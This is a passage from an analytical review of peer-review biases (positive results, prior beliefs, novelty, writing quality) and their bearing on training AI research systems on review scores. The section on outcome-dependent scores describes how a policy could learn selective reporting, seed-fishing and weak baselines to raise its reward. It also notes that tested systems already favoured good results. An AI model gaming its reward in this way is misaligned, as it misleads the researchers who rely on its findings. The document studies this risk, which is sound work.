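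Cheap papers may also reduce the amount of checking. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery*, model this as a game between authors and reviewers. Let *x* be the share of authors who write mainly to get accepted, as opposed to doing riskier exploratory work, and *y* the share of reviews that rely on superficial signs of quality. The advantage of writing for acceptance, $D_A$, and the advantage of superficial reviewing, $D_R$, are

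$$D_A = \alpha + \beta y, \qquad D_R = \gamma + \kappa x$$

If $\beta$ is positive, superficial reviewing increases the incentive to write for acceptance. If $\kappa$ is positive, papers written for acceptance add to reviewers' workload and make careful reviewing harder. When $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are negative but $\alpha+\beta$ and $\gamma+\kappa$ are positive, there are two stable outcomes, meaning that neither group gains by changing its behaviour alone. Either authors explore and reviewers check carefully, or authors write for acceptance and reviewers skim.

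In one variation, Liu and colleagues doubled the number of papers that acceptance-oriented authors produce. This made the careful outcome unstable, even though reviewing had not worsened first. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real conference. More reviewers or claims that are easier to verify could also keep a heavier workload from making reviews superficial.

Later readers also have too many papers to check. They can correct the literature only if they have time to test the papers that matter, and a system that writes papers faster than people can reproduce them adds to the backlog. But software can save a complete record of its experiments, which human researchers seldom do. With that record, reviewers could check much of what they now miss in AI-generated papers.

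## Whether reviewers favour positive results and results they already believe

An experiment's results can change how reviewers judge its methods. Outcome bias leads them to favour positive results, in which a treatment or method works, over null results, in which it makes no detectable difference. Confirmation bias leads them to favour results that agree with what they already believe. The two biases usually favour the same results, because researchers mostly test ideas they expect to work. They conflict when a reviewer doubts the idea being tested. For example, confirmation bias would lead a reviewer who is sceptical about telepathy to prefer a null result.

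### Positive and null versions of the same study

In an experiment published in 2010, Emerson and colleagues sent a fabricated trial report to 238 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals. The trial compared antibiotics given only before surgery with antibiotics that continued for another 24 hours. Each reviewer received one of two versions at random. One treatment did better in the first version, and there was no clear difference in the second. The versions were otherwise identical and contained the same five planted errors. Of the 238 reviewers, 210 returned a review.

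| | Positive version | Null version |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who recommended publication | 97.3% | 80.0% |
| Average number of planted errors found | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Average score for the methods section | 8.24 | 7.53 |

All three differences were statistically significant, but the size of the bias may depend a lot on the venue. According to Science News' *Journal bias*, 98% of reviewers at one journal recommended the positive version and 71% the null one. At the other journal, the figures were 97% and 90%, a difference that could be due to chance. The reviewers also knew that a test manuscript might arrive that year, which may have made them more careful than usual.

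The methods sections were identical, so the reviewers' reaction to the result affected their methods scores too. Scoring each criterion separately may therefore not isolate the quality of the work.

Economists show a similar preference. In *The Null Result Penalty*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022) gave each of 480 researchers from leading economics departments short descriptions of four studies. One described a trial of $8,000 grants for students from low-income families. Some respondents read that the grants raised the graduation rate by 6.6 percentage points, and others read that the increase was 1.1 points. The standard error was 2.9 points in both versions, so only the larger effect was statistically significant.

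Researchers surveyed thought a study was 14.1 percentage points less likely to be published if its result was null. They also rated its quality 0.37 standard deviations lower and its importance 0.33 standard deviations lower, and they expected other researchers to rate its quality 0.46 standard deviations lower. Journal editors penalised null results about as much as PhD students did, so inexperience doesn't explain the penalty. Only 3.4% of the people invited took part, and they judged short summaries of hypothetical studies rather than reviewing papers.

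Evidence from real submissions suggests a smaller effect. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* followed medical manuscripts and found that the odds of publication were 1.30 times as high for positive studies, after adjusting for study quality and other characteristics. The 95% interval ran from 0.87 to 1.96, so there may have been no bias. Emerson's percentages correspond to an odds ratio of about 9. The two figures measure different things, because editors can overrule reviewers, and authors may submit null results only when the study is unusually strong. Even so, the gap is a good reason not to assume that every venue is as biased as Emerson's two journals were on that one manuscript.

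*Metascience on Peer Review* describes a 2015 field experiment, run at a psychology conference, that varied whether a study's main result was statistically significant. Discover notes that earlier experiments with similar designs generally found larger effects. The organisers were keen on open science, and the reviewers may have been unusually aware of publication bias.

Authors seem to do much of the selecting for significant results before they submit. Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias*, examined submissions to an economics journal and found that results already bunched around the thresholds for statistical significance. Reviewers recommended significant results more often, but editors were more likely to reject marginally significant ones without review, and the whole process had little effect on the distribution of results. Reviewers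 may still contribute to the selection, because authors may choose results they expect reviewers to want.

### Results that fit what reviewers believe

*Publication Prejudices* (Mahoney, 1977) reports the classic experiment on confirmation bias. Mahoney recruited 75 guest reviewers from a journal of behaviourist psychology and received 67 reviews. He sent them versions of a manuscript about an experiment on whether rewarding children for an activity makes them less interested in it once the rewards stop, which behaviourists mostly denied. In the first version, the rewarded children stayed the most interested. In the second, they ended up the least interested. Mahoney produced the second version by swapping the labels and data of two groups, so the effect was equally clear in both. A third version had no results, and two more had ambiguous results with discussions that leaned in opposite directions.

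Reviewers used a scale from 0 to 6. The last column shows how many of them noticed an accidental mistake in the methods section, which said that eight children had been divided into groups of three.

| Results in the manuscript | Methods | Scientific contribution | Recommendation | Noticed the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree with behaviourism | 4.2 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Contradict behaviourism | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71% |
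| None | 3.4 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 36% |
| Ambiguous, behaviourist discussion | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 54% |
| Ambiguous, critical discussion | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 29% |

Comparing the first two rows isolates confirmation bias, since neither version reported a null result. The ambiguous versions did worst, whichever side the discussion took. Reviewers may have a separate preference for clear findings, but the discussion section could also explain the difference, since only the ambiguous versions had one.

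The experiment was small, and the percentages in the first two rows represent 3 of 12 reviewers and 10 of 14. The difference in methods scores was 1.8 points, with a 95% interval from roughly zero to 3.5, and a test across all five groups found no significant difference in those scores. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, points out that a few lenient or harsh reviewers in one group could have produced the gaps, and that Mahoney did not report whether the groups were otherwise similar. Mahoney also inferred the reviewers' beliefs from their connection with the journal. Boudreau doubts that they all shared those beliefs, and a comment from one reviewer who saw no results supports this doubt. The reviewer wrote that the study would deserve publication only if the rewarded children's performance got worse.

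To deal with the problem of unknown beliefs, the first experiment in Koehler (1993) instilled weak or strong beliefs about fictitious issues in 297 graduate students in the sciences, then presented them with studies of high or low quality. According to MacCoun's (1998) *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, the students rated studies that agreed with their new beliefs more favourably, and more so when the beliefs were strong.

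For the second experiment, Koehler mailed a report of a made-up telepathy study to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics of extrasensory perception, according to the blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013). Only 38% of the parapsychologists and 30% of the sceptics replied, about 113 people in total, divided among several versions of the report. Both groups gave better ratings to results they agreed with. The sceptics seemed more biased than the parapsychologists, but the evidence for that difference was weak (p < 0.10). In both of Koehler's experiments, the bias was larger for general judgements, such as overall methodological quality, than for specific ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate.

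Later studies mostly agree. *Biased Evaluation of Abstracts Depending on Topic and Conclusion* (Hergovich, Schott and Burger, 2010) offers further evidence of confirmation bias among psychologists. *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief* (Masnick and Zimmerman) describes an experiment in which 94 people rated a study's methodology higher when its result confirmed their prediction. A 2023 poster by Doebel and Hassani, *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations*, reports that beliefs swayed psychological scientists more than undergraduates, so expertise does not obviously protect against this bias.

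In *Bias in the evaluation of psychology studies*, 100 people with a background in psychology each read one of two nearly identical abstracts. They rated the findings as stronger and more valid when the abstract presented them as neuroscience than when it presented them as parapsychology. Those who believed more strongly in paranormal phenomena rated the parapsychology version higher. However, MacCoun reports that the effect of prior belief is robust among people with extreme attitudes but hard to replicate among those with moderate ones, so reviewers of an ordinary paper about optimisers or datasets may not care enough for it to matter much.

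### When distrust is rational

A reviewer can trust a study less because of its result without being prejudiced, just as someone who sees a thermometer read 40°C on a snowy day can sensibly conclude that the thermometer is broken.

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is an 80% chance that a method works and a 70% chance that a study of it is sound. A sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time, and a flawed one is no better than a coin toss. A sound study would then report that the method fails with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, and a flawed one with probability 0.5. By Bayes' theorem, once the reviewer reads that the method failed,

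$$P(\text{sound}\mid\text{failed}) = \frac{0.7\times0.26}{0.7\times0.26+0.3\times0.5}\approx 0.55$$

If the study had reported success, the same calculation would give a 78% chance that it is sound. The reviewer therefore has good reason to trust the study that reports success more, even though the methods sections are identical. If the reviewer had no expectation either way, and gave the method a 50% chance of working, the study would be 70% likely to be sound whatever it reported.

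Null results can also be less informative than positive ones. Suppose a small experiment has a 50% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false positive if there is none. Starting from even odds, a significant result raises the probability of a real effect to 91%, while a null result lowers it only to 34%. If the experiment were large enough to detect a real effect 90% of the time, a null result would lower the probability to about 10%. Reviewers can therefore reasonably penalise null results from small experiments, but a careful reviewer would reduce the penalty for larger ones.

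MacCoun argues that prior beliefs can justify different conclusions from the same evidence, but not different judgements of how strong that evidence is. Chopra and colleagues found this kind of misjudgement in a second experiment with 95 graduate students and early career researchers, who rated null results as 1.27 standard deviations less precise than significant ones, even though the standard errors were identical.

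Chopra and colleagues also told some respondents in the main experiment what experts had predicted. If people penalise null results for being surprising, the penalty should shrink when the experts expected no effect. It didn't, although the estimate is imprecise. When told that the experts had predicted a large effect, respondents rated a null result's chance of publication a further 6.3 percentage points lower. That extra penalty fits the Bayesian defence, but it conflicts with the defence that journals have limited space and should favour results that change people's minds.

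The lower methods scores that reviewers gave the null version in Emerson's experiment are also hard to defend. Her colleague Seth Leopold told Science News that surgeons were still debating which antibiotic regimen to use, and that either result would have been equally likely to affect patient care. Reviewers as a group should therefore have had little reason to find the null version suspicious or unimportant. Scoring its methods lower would have been rational only if they suspected faults that the text didn't mention.

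The extra errors reviewers found are more ambiguous evidence of bias, because it makes sense to search harder when a result looks wrong. But a reviewer who does this will miss more errors in papers with welcome results, so the final scores still favour those papers.

### What outcome-dependent scores reward

Even rational reviewers can produce a bad reward signal. Suppose an AI system honestly runs the same study twice and, by chance, gets a positive result once and a null result once. The research is equally good, but the paper with the positive result gets a higher reward. If the system had no influence over which result it got, this difference would be random error and would average out over training, but in practice the system can influence which result goes into the paper.

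Suppose there is no real effect and each analysis has a 5% chance of a false positive. A policy that runs one analysis and reports it gets a positive result 5% of the time. A policy that tries *k* independent analyses and reports only the most favourable gets one with probability $1-0.95^k$. If a positive result raises the reward by $\Delta$, selective reporting gains an average of

$$\Delta\left[(1-0.95^k)-0.05\right]$$

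With ten analyses, this is 0.35$\Delta$. If the reward were the chance that a reviewer recommends publication, $\Delta$ would be Emerson's gap of 17.3 points, and selective reporting would add about 6 points to the reward.

Group relative policy optimisation can magnify this small difference by rescaling the rewards within each group. If four papers describe the same study and differ only in that one has a positive result, the advantage $A_j$ is +1.73 for that paper and −0.58 for the other three, however small the difference $\Delta$ is. Real candidates would also differ in other ways, which would dilute the effect.

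A policy rewarded for positive results can get more of them by choosing better ideas or by running experiments large enough to detect real effects, and both are good things to learn. In engineering, a method that works is usually worth more than one that doesn't. But trying another random seed or comparing against a weaker baseline is easier than having a better idea, and the score doesn't distinguish between them. The systems that Luo and colleagues tested already favoured experiments with good test results, without training on review scores.

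Confirmation bias is a shared bias only to the extent that reviewers share the belief. Suppose a result gains $\delta$ points from reviewers who agree with it and loses $\delta$ from those who disagree. If a share *q* of reviewers agree, the average over many reviews shifts by

$$\delta(2q-1)$$

Suppose reviewers score a result $\delta$ higher if they already believe it and $\delta$ lower if they don't. When reviewers are evenly split, the average score doesn't shift, and the bias only adds random error. When 90% believe the result, the average rises by 0.8$\delta$, and more reviews won't remove that shift. A policy trained on such scores would learn to produce results that confirm what the field already thinks, and the field often learns least from those results.

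### The gap in the evidence from machine learning

There seems to be no published experiment in which reviewers at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS received versions of a paper that differed only in the results. The nearest evidence is indirect and comes from *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024), which examined research that uses machine learning to solve the differential equations of fluid flow. Of 232 abstracts that mentioned positive or negative results, 220 mentioned only positive ones and the other 12 mentioned both. The paper calls this share of positive results unusually high compared with other sciences.

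This pattern doesn't show what reviewers prefer, because authors may never write up failures, or may adjust a method until it beats some baseline. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* attributes part of the excess of positive results to comparisons with weak baselines. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) attributes the bias to both authors and journals, and says their shares are not trivial to separate. There are also few places to submit negative results. *Position* (2024), which calls on machine learning researchers to embrace such results, mentions a NeurIPS workshop for them and a dedicated online journal that has seen little recent activity.

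The findings from medicine and psychology may not transfer well to machine learning, where the bias could be stronger or weaker. A null result in medicine can change how doctors treat patients, but a new machine learning method that fails to beat existing ones may interest almost nobody. Machine learning reviewers might therefore penalise null results more heavily than medical reviewers do, and they would have better reason to do so.

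Language models may have their own bias. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) suggests that models trained on a mostly positive literature may lack the knowledge to recognise flawed work. It proposes giving model reviewers examples of failed research to see whether they find more errors. A simpler test would be to change only a paper's results and score it again. This would be much easier with a reward model than with people, because the model can score the second version with no memory of the first.

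### Reviewing before the results are known

One remedy is to hide the results from reviewers. In a registered report, researchers submit their question and methods before collecting data. If reviewers approve the plan, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Less bias towards positive results is a plausible reason for the gap, but probably not the only one. Many registered reports repeat earlier studies, and researchers may choose the format when they doubt the hypothesis.

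In a small direct test in Mahoney's experiment, reviewers who saw no results gave an average recommendation of 3.4, compared with 3.2 from those who saw results they liked and 1.8 from those who saw results they disliked. Several found the task awkward, and one couldn't see how anyone could write the introduction and methods without having the results. A less drastic approach than hiding the results is to ask reviewers how they would have judged the study if it had found the opposite. MacCoun describes an experiment in which this instruction eliminated the bias, while telling people to be unbiased did not.

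*HARK Side of Deep Learning* proposes a similar process for machine learning, with reviewers improving and accepting a plan before anyone runs the experiments. It says this wouldn't suit every paper, mainly because good reviewers are scarce. Waiting for review is less of an obstacle for an AI system, since a reward model could score the plan in seconds. The developer would have to make sure the system hadn't already run the experiments and written the plan to match the results.

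Results-blind scores also leave out evidence of a study's value. *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (2021) assumes that research is valuable when it changes what scientists believe. Reviewers of a plan can only guess whether it will, while reviewers of a finished study can see the result. A researcher whose project is unlikely to succeed may therefore do better under ordinary review, which can reward a rare success generously. Rewarding a policy only for its plans would also not train it to carry them out carefully.

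Reward models for research ideas can be affected by outcome bias even though an untested idea has no results, because their labels usually come from reviews of finished papers. The reviewers whose novelty scores trained part of *LDC* had already seen the experimental results, and they may have rated ideas as more novel when the experiments succeeded.

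## Whether reviewers mark down unconventional work

Scientists have long complained that peer review favours safe research. *Is novel research worth doing* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) retells one of their examples, in which *Nature* rejected Enrico Fermi's paper on the weak interaction for being "too removed from reality". Such stories don't prove a bias, because nobody collects the unusual papers that reviewers were right to reject. But if most reviewers do share a bias against unusual work, a policy trained on their scores would learn to be conventional.

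### How studies measure novelty

Most large studies measure novelty by looking for unusual combinations, on the theory that new ideas recombine old ones. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) measured a research proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a large database of biomedical papers. A librarian gave each proposal about 12 keywords from a standard medical vocabulary.

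Teplitskiy and colleagues used the journals that a manuscript cites. They gave each pair of journals *i* and *j* a score:

$$z_{ij}=\frac{o_{ij}-\mathrm{mean}(e_{ij})}{\mathrm{sd}(e_{ij})}$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is how often papers cited both journals that year, and $e_{ij}$ is how often they did so in simulations that shuffle citations at random. A low score means an unusual pair. A manuscript's novelty depends on its most unusual pairs (the 10th percentile of its scores), and its conventionality depends on its typical ones (the median). A manuscript can therefore rank high on both if it adds a few unusual pairs to an otherwise ordinary reference list.

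Both measures miss new ideas that use familiar elements. A radically new training method would look conventional if its paper cited only ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, while a routine application of a standard neural network to soil samples might look novel. Shibayama (2026) lists alternatives, including measuring how far a paper's text is from earlier texts and asking an AI system how novel the paper is.

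Expert ratings avoid this problem, but a high novelty score may mean little more than that the reviewer liked the paper. ICLR asked reviewers in 2022 and 2023 to score technical and empirical novelty. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026) took the 100 highest-rated and 100 lowest-rated papers on each score, keeping only papers on which reviewers largely agreed. A paper's group correctly predicted its acceptance or rejection 93.5% of the time for technical novelty and 97.0% for empirical novelty. The link would be weaker among ordinary papers, and ICLR's questions covered significance as well as novelty.

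### Research proposals

Boudreau and colleagues ran their experiment inside a real competition for research on endocrine disease at a US medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 medical researchers, who rated the likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them. Ratings fell by an estimated 2.67 points, or about one standard deviation, from the least to the most novel proposal. However, ratings rose with novelty among the less novel proposals, and the penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth.

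Novelty was not assigned at random, so Boudreau and colleagues controlled for topic, length and the applicant's publication record, among other things. They had this information only for applicants from the host university, which left 689 ratings of at most 72 proposals. The penalty for extreme novelty may therefore rest on a dozen or so proposals. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't seem to explain it, because the same reviewers scored the proposals furthest from their own expertise about one point higher than the closest ones. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that experts notice more flaws in work close to their own, but misjudge ideas that are new to everyone.

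Another possibility is that very novel proposals really are worse bets on average. The experiment can't rule this out, since nobody knows how good the proposals were.

Citations give some idea of how novel work turns out. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan's *Bias against novelty in science* (2016) tracked citations to 1,056,936 articles published in 2001 and measured novelty by rare combinations of cited journals. Citations to novel papers varied more, so novel research was riskier. Novel papers were also less likely to be among the most cited at first, and Wang and colleagues report that moderately novel ones needed at least nine years to show an advantage. The extra citations came from other fields, not the paper's own. Reviewers usually come from a paper's own field, so they may be poorly placed to see a novel paper's value.

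Highly novel papers also appeared in journals with an 18% lower impact factor, a measure of how often a journal's recent papers are cited. Higher-impact journals may have rejected them, or their authors may have chosen to submit to lower-impact ones. The delay in citations matters for studies that test review scores against citations over two or three years, because a reviewer who correctly recognised an unusual paper's value would appear to be wrong.

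Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026) describes a study by Qian and colleagues of proposals to two US funders, the NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF). Proposals with more signs of language model use were less distinctive at both funders, and they were more likely to win funding at the NIH but not at the NSF. NIH reviewers may prefer proposals that resemble what the agency already funds, or they may prefer clearer writing. Qian says the team can only speculate about the reason.

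### Finished papers

Teplitskiy and colleagues found no penalty for unconventional work when they analysed 20,538 manuscripts submitted to two life science journals, *Cell* and *Cell Reports*, and 6,785 submitted to 47 physics journals. The table shows the differences between the top and bottom fifths of manuscripts, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Most novel fifth | Most conventional fifth |
|---|---|---|
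| Editor sends the manuscript to reviewers | +5.6 | +14.6 |
| Reviewer recommends acceptance or revision | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Editor accepts it, given equally positive reviews | +7.0 | weak link |
| Acceptance overall | +5.9 | +19.9 |

Manuscripts with both qualities generally did best. Drawing on many different journals was a disadvantage, however, which may reflect a dislike of interdisciplinary work.

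The preference for novelty came mainly from editors. Among manuscripts with equally positive reviews, editors at *Cell* accepted the most novel 18.1 points more often than the least novel. Reviewers were roughly neutral overall, though those at the physics journals favoured novel manuscripts by 5.8 points. A reward model trained on reviewers' scores would therefore miss much of this preference, while one trained on final decisions would learn some of it.

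Missing data could account for part of the result. Teplitskiy and colleagues could usually measure a rejected manuscript's novelty only if it later appeared elsewhere, and they failed to trace 46.1% of *Cell*'s rejections. Suppose journals accept 20% of both novel and ordinary manuscripts, but researchers can trace 45% of the rejected novel ones and 60% of the rejected ordinary ones. The acceptance rates would then appear to be 36% and 29%, a larger gap than the one in the study, so even a modest difference in tracing could matter. However, there is no evidence that novel rejections are harder to trace, and the results were similar in a smaller set of *Cell* submissions for which the original manuscripts were available.

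There is less evidence about machine learning conferences. In an analysis by Kargaran and colleagues, complaints about novelty and contribution were the best predictor of ICLR ratings, so reviewers there clearly dislike papers that seem to add too little. It is harder to tell whether they also dislike papers that are too unusual.

Huang ranked ICLR papers by review score and by how much the direction of research changed after them. Papers followed by more citations between separate topics ranked 15 percentile points lower by score than by this measure of influence. Reviewers seemed to overrate topics including text-to-video generation and vision transformers, which were both fashionable, and quantum machine learning was the most underrated topic.

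This is weak evidence that reviewers favor fashionable topics. The two rankings are almost unrelated overall, so a topic can look overrated just because its papers have low values on the measure of influence, even if reviewers treated them like any others. Low values are especially likely in a fast-growing topic, where many groups improve the same method instead of changing direction.

### Why proposals and papers may fare differently

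The results for proposals and papers can both be right, because finished papers include results. Suppose a reviewer thinks a surprising idea has a 10% chance of being true. That is a good reason to doubt a proposal based on it. Now suppose the researchers have done the study, and it had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false positive. If the result is positive, the probability that the idea is true becomes

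$$\frac{0.1\times0.8}{0.1\times0.8+0.9\times0.05}\approx 0.64$$

An unbiased reviewer could reject a proposal for unconventional work and welcome the paper reporting it. Teplitskiy and colleagues suggest this explanation, citing the model in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*. Researchers also abandon many unusual projects that fail, so the novel manuscripts that reach journals have been filtered in a way that proposals have not.

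The degree of novelty matters too. Reviewers in the grant experiment marked down only the most novel proposals, and the manuscripts that did best at journals combined unusual elements with familiar ones. Both results fit a preference for moderate novelty. But each study ranked novelty within its own pool and by its own measure, so the top fifth of one pool may be no more radical than the middle of the other.

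For AI systems that write papers, the journal and conference evidence is more relevant, and it gives little reason to expect a strong penalty for novelty. For systems that propose ideas, the grant evidence applies if human experts score the ideas. A reward model trained on conference reviews could give too much credit for novelty in untested ideas, because its labels come from reviewers who had already seen results.

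### When reviewers disagree about unusual work

Peer review could also favour conventional work even if reviewers don't dislike novelty, if they disagree more about unusual papers and the conference's decision rule handles disagreement badly. Suppose a solid paper A gets ratings of 6, 6 and 6, while an unusual paper B gets 9, 7 and 2.

| Rule | Paper A | Paper B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 6 | 6 | tie |
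| Median | 6 | 7 | B |
| Lowest rating (a veto) | 6 | 2 | A |
| Highest rating | 6 | 9 | B |

Averaging gives paper B's 9 and its 2 equal weight. A third paper rated 7, 6 and 6 would beat paper B, although none of its reviewers is enthusiastic. A veto rule rejects paper B outright, which is right if the 2 came from the only reviewer who found a fatal error, but wrong if it came from someone who didn't understand the idea.

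The two rules have quite different effects over many papers. Suppose conventional and unusual papers both deserve a 6 on average and each paper has three reviewers, but individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 for conventional papers and 2 for unusual ones. If ratings are normally distributed, the chances of acceptance are as follows.

| Rule | Conventional paper | Unusual paper |
|---|---|---|
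| Average of at least 7 | 4% | 19% |
| Average of at least 5 | 96% | 81% |
| No rating below 5 | 60% | 33% |

Requiring a high average rating favours unusual papers, because their averages vary more and some pass by luck. Letting a single reviewer veto a paper hurts them. A reward model trained to predict the average rating would remove the luck. It would give both unusual and conventional papers about a 6, so neither would reach a 7.

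Area chairs can depart from the average score, and *What Drives Paper Acceptance* (2025) examined how they treat disagreement between reviewers in ICLR data from 2017 to 2025. More varied ratings went with a lower chance of acceptance among high-scoring and borderline papers, but a slightly higher chance among low-scoring papers. This may be partly because ratings can't vary much when their average is near the end of the scale, as it is for the best papers in the high-scoring group and the worst in the low-scoring group.

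Discussion can make one low rating act more like a veto. In *Conservatism Gets Funded*, Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in two real grant competitions, with 369 evaluators and 97 projects. Evaluators who were shown scores lower than their own reduced their ratings more than those shown higher scores raised theirs. At ICLR 2025, by contrast, far more scores rose than fell during discussion, but there the authors could answer the criticism.

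Scientists may want funders to consider disagreement among reviewers. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) asked biomedical researchers who had won NIH grants to rank proposals with made-up review scores. The researchers would accept an average score 0.1 points lower if the variance of the scores was 1 higher. At that rate, paper B's variance of 8.7 would be worth almost 0.9 points, enough to rank it well above paper A. Experts closest to a proposal's topic tolerated disagreement most, and using their preferences would reverse about 10% of funding decisions. The study shows what scientists want to fund, but it did not test whether divisive projects turn out better. In Wang's comparison of rejected ICLR papers with equal average scores, one enthusiastic rating did not predict more citations.

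The main problem with this explanation is that there is little sign that unusual research is especially divisive. Boudreau and colleagues found no wider spread of ratings for novel research proposals, and Teplitskiy and colleagues found no more disagreement about novel manuscripts. The second finding is less conclusive, because they counted only whether each recommendation was positive or negative, so a 9 and a 7 would have looked the same. At ICLR, Huang found that the variance of an accepted paper's ratings was unrelated to how much it redirected later research. People do disagree more about novelty in other fields. Nautilus' *Why We Reject New Ideas* describes experiments by Johnson and Proudfoot that found this for films and business pitches, and Johnson told the University of Utah that people then take the mixed reviews as a bad sign. Averages and vetoes could still hurt research papers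 that do divide reviewers.

### Language models as judges of novelty

Language models may treat novelty differently from people. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Machado of 139 Austrian grant proposals. Human evaluators were more likely to select proposals that people had rated as more novel, but GPT-4o was not.

The contrast may exaggerate the model's conservatism. If people rate a proposal as novel partly because they like it, as the ICLR scores suggest, their novelty ratings will match human selections better than a model's, even if the model values novelty just as much. Machado's sample is also small, as the paper's title says, and GPT-4o is now old. The weight people give to novelty can also change during a competition. Kolarz and Machado (2025), in *Inside the Funding Process*, used generative AI to analyse reviews from an Austrian funding programme and found that novelty mattered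 more in the first stage and scientific quality more in the second.

Liu and colleagues also cite a finding consistent with Machado's result. Shin and colleagues (2025) found that, compared with human experts, off-the-shelf language models focused on technical validity and overlooked novelty. A developer who used such a model as the scorer could therefore get a more conservative reward than human reviewers would give.

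Asking a model about novelty directly may not solve this. Huang had GPT-4o mini rate the disruptive potential of every ICLR paper from its title and abstract. In pairs of one paper from the 2% most cited and one from the rest, the more cited paper got the higher rating only 42% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. Huang instructed the model not to confuse disruption with citations, so this is an imperfect test. But the model also gave most of ICLR's best paper winners the same rating, 7 out of 10, so a training procedure couldn't use the ratings to tell those papers apart.

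## How writing and presentation change the score of the same research

The effect of writing on scores is simple to test because, unlike a study's novelty, the writing is easy to change after the study is finished. Researchers give some judges the original paper and others a rewritten version, then compare the scores. If the rewrite didn't change the research, the average difference in scores comes from presentation.

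### Human judges

Feld, Lines and Ross (2023), in *Writing Matters*, ran such an experiment with 30 papers by economics PhD students in New Zealand, most of whom were not native English speakers. Two professional editors spent a total of six hours on each paper, mainly on the title, abstract and introduction. The editors weren't economists, and the students checked that the meaning had not changed. Thirty economists then each judged five original papers and five edited ones, never seeing both versions of the same paper. Nobody told them about the editing, and only six guessed that the study was about writing.

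| Economists' judgement | Original papers | Change after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | – | +0.4 points on an 11-point scale (0.20 standard deviations) |
| Chance of accepting the paper for a conference | 58.8% | +8.4 percentage points |
| Chance that a good journal will publish it | 33.1% | +4.1 percentage points |
| Chance of rejecting it without review, as an editor | 47.7% | −5.1 percentage points (not significant) |

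A gain of 0.20 standard deviations would lift an average rating to about the 58th percentile. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.40 standard deviations. The economists spent a median of only 4.5 minutes on each paper, which is closer to screening than to a full review. A reviewer who spends two hours on a paper might look past poor writing, or might grow more frustrated with it.

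The editing also raised the economists' ratings of the writing by 0.20 standard deviations, about as much as it raised their ratings of the paper as a whole. Giving writing a separate score would therefore not have kept it from affecting the other scores.

Editing raised the overall quality ratings of poorly written papers by 0.29 standard deviations and those of well-written papers by 0.12, but that difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, AI systems may have less to gain from editing than these students did, because AI first drafts contain few language mistakes. Feld and colleagues found only one earlier experiment on scientists' ratings of academic papers. In that experiment, by Armstrong in 1980, experts instead rated papers lower when the writing was better, but Armstrong rewrote only the conclusions of four management papers.

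Good editing makes a paper easier to understand, so judges may be right to reward it. *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) tested a change that could not help anyone understand the research. Eriksson recruited 200 people with postgraduate degrees, mostly master's, through an online labour market and had them rate the research in two published abstracts from 0 to 100. One of the two, chosen at random, ended with an extra sentence containing an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The equation's symbols corresponded to nothing in the abstract.

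| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |
| All | 200 | +4.7 |

Most machine learning reviewers belong in the first row, which shows no sign of a benefit (95% interval about −6 to +3). Experience reading research reports did not protect people from the effect, but knowing the relevant subject may have. Eriksson cites a similar study by Weisberg and colleagues in which irrelevant neuroscience made explanations more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists. A machine learning reviewer would probably notice a meaningless equation, but could still be impressed by a proof from an unfamiliar branch of mathematics.

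The evidence on promotional language is only correlational. *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science* (Peng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) and *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) counted how often 139 promotional words, such as "unique" and "revolutionary", appeared in funded and rejected grant proposals. The two studies share most of their authors and two of their funders, so they are not independent. After controlling for the applicant's record and other factors, Qiu and colleagues found that proposals with one percentage point more promotional words had 47% higher odds of funding at the Novo Nordisk Foundation and 51% higher odds at the NIH.

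These effects are smaller than they sound, because promotional words make up only about 1% of a typical proposal, and one percentage point more would double them. They made up 1.02% of the words in proposals the foundation funded and 0.98% in those it rejected, a difference of about one word in a proposal of average length.

Reviewers may also learn something true about a proposal from its promotional words. Peng and colleagues found more of these words in proposals that cited unusual combinations of earlier work, a common measure of novelty. But this measure did not predict funding at the foundation, so it doesn't explain why proposals with more promotional words did better. Those proposals may have had other merits that the measure misses.

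### Language models as judges

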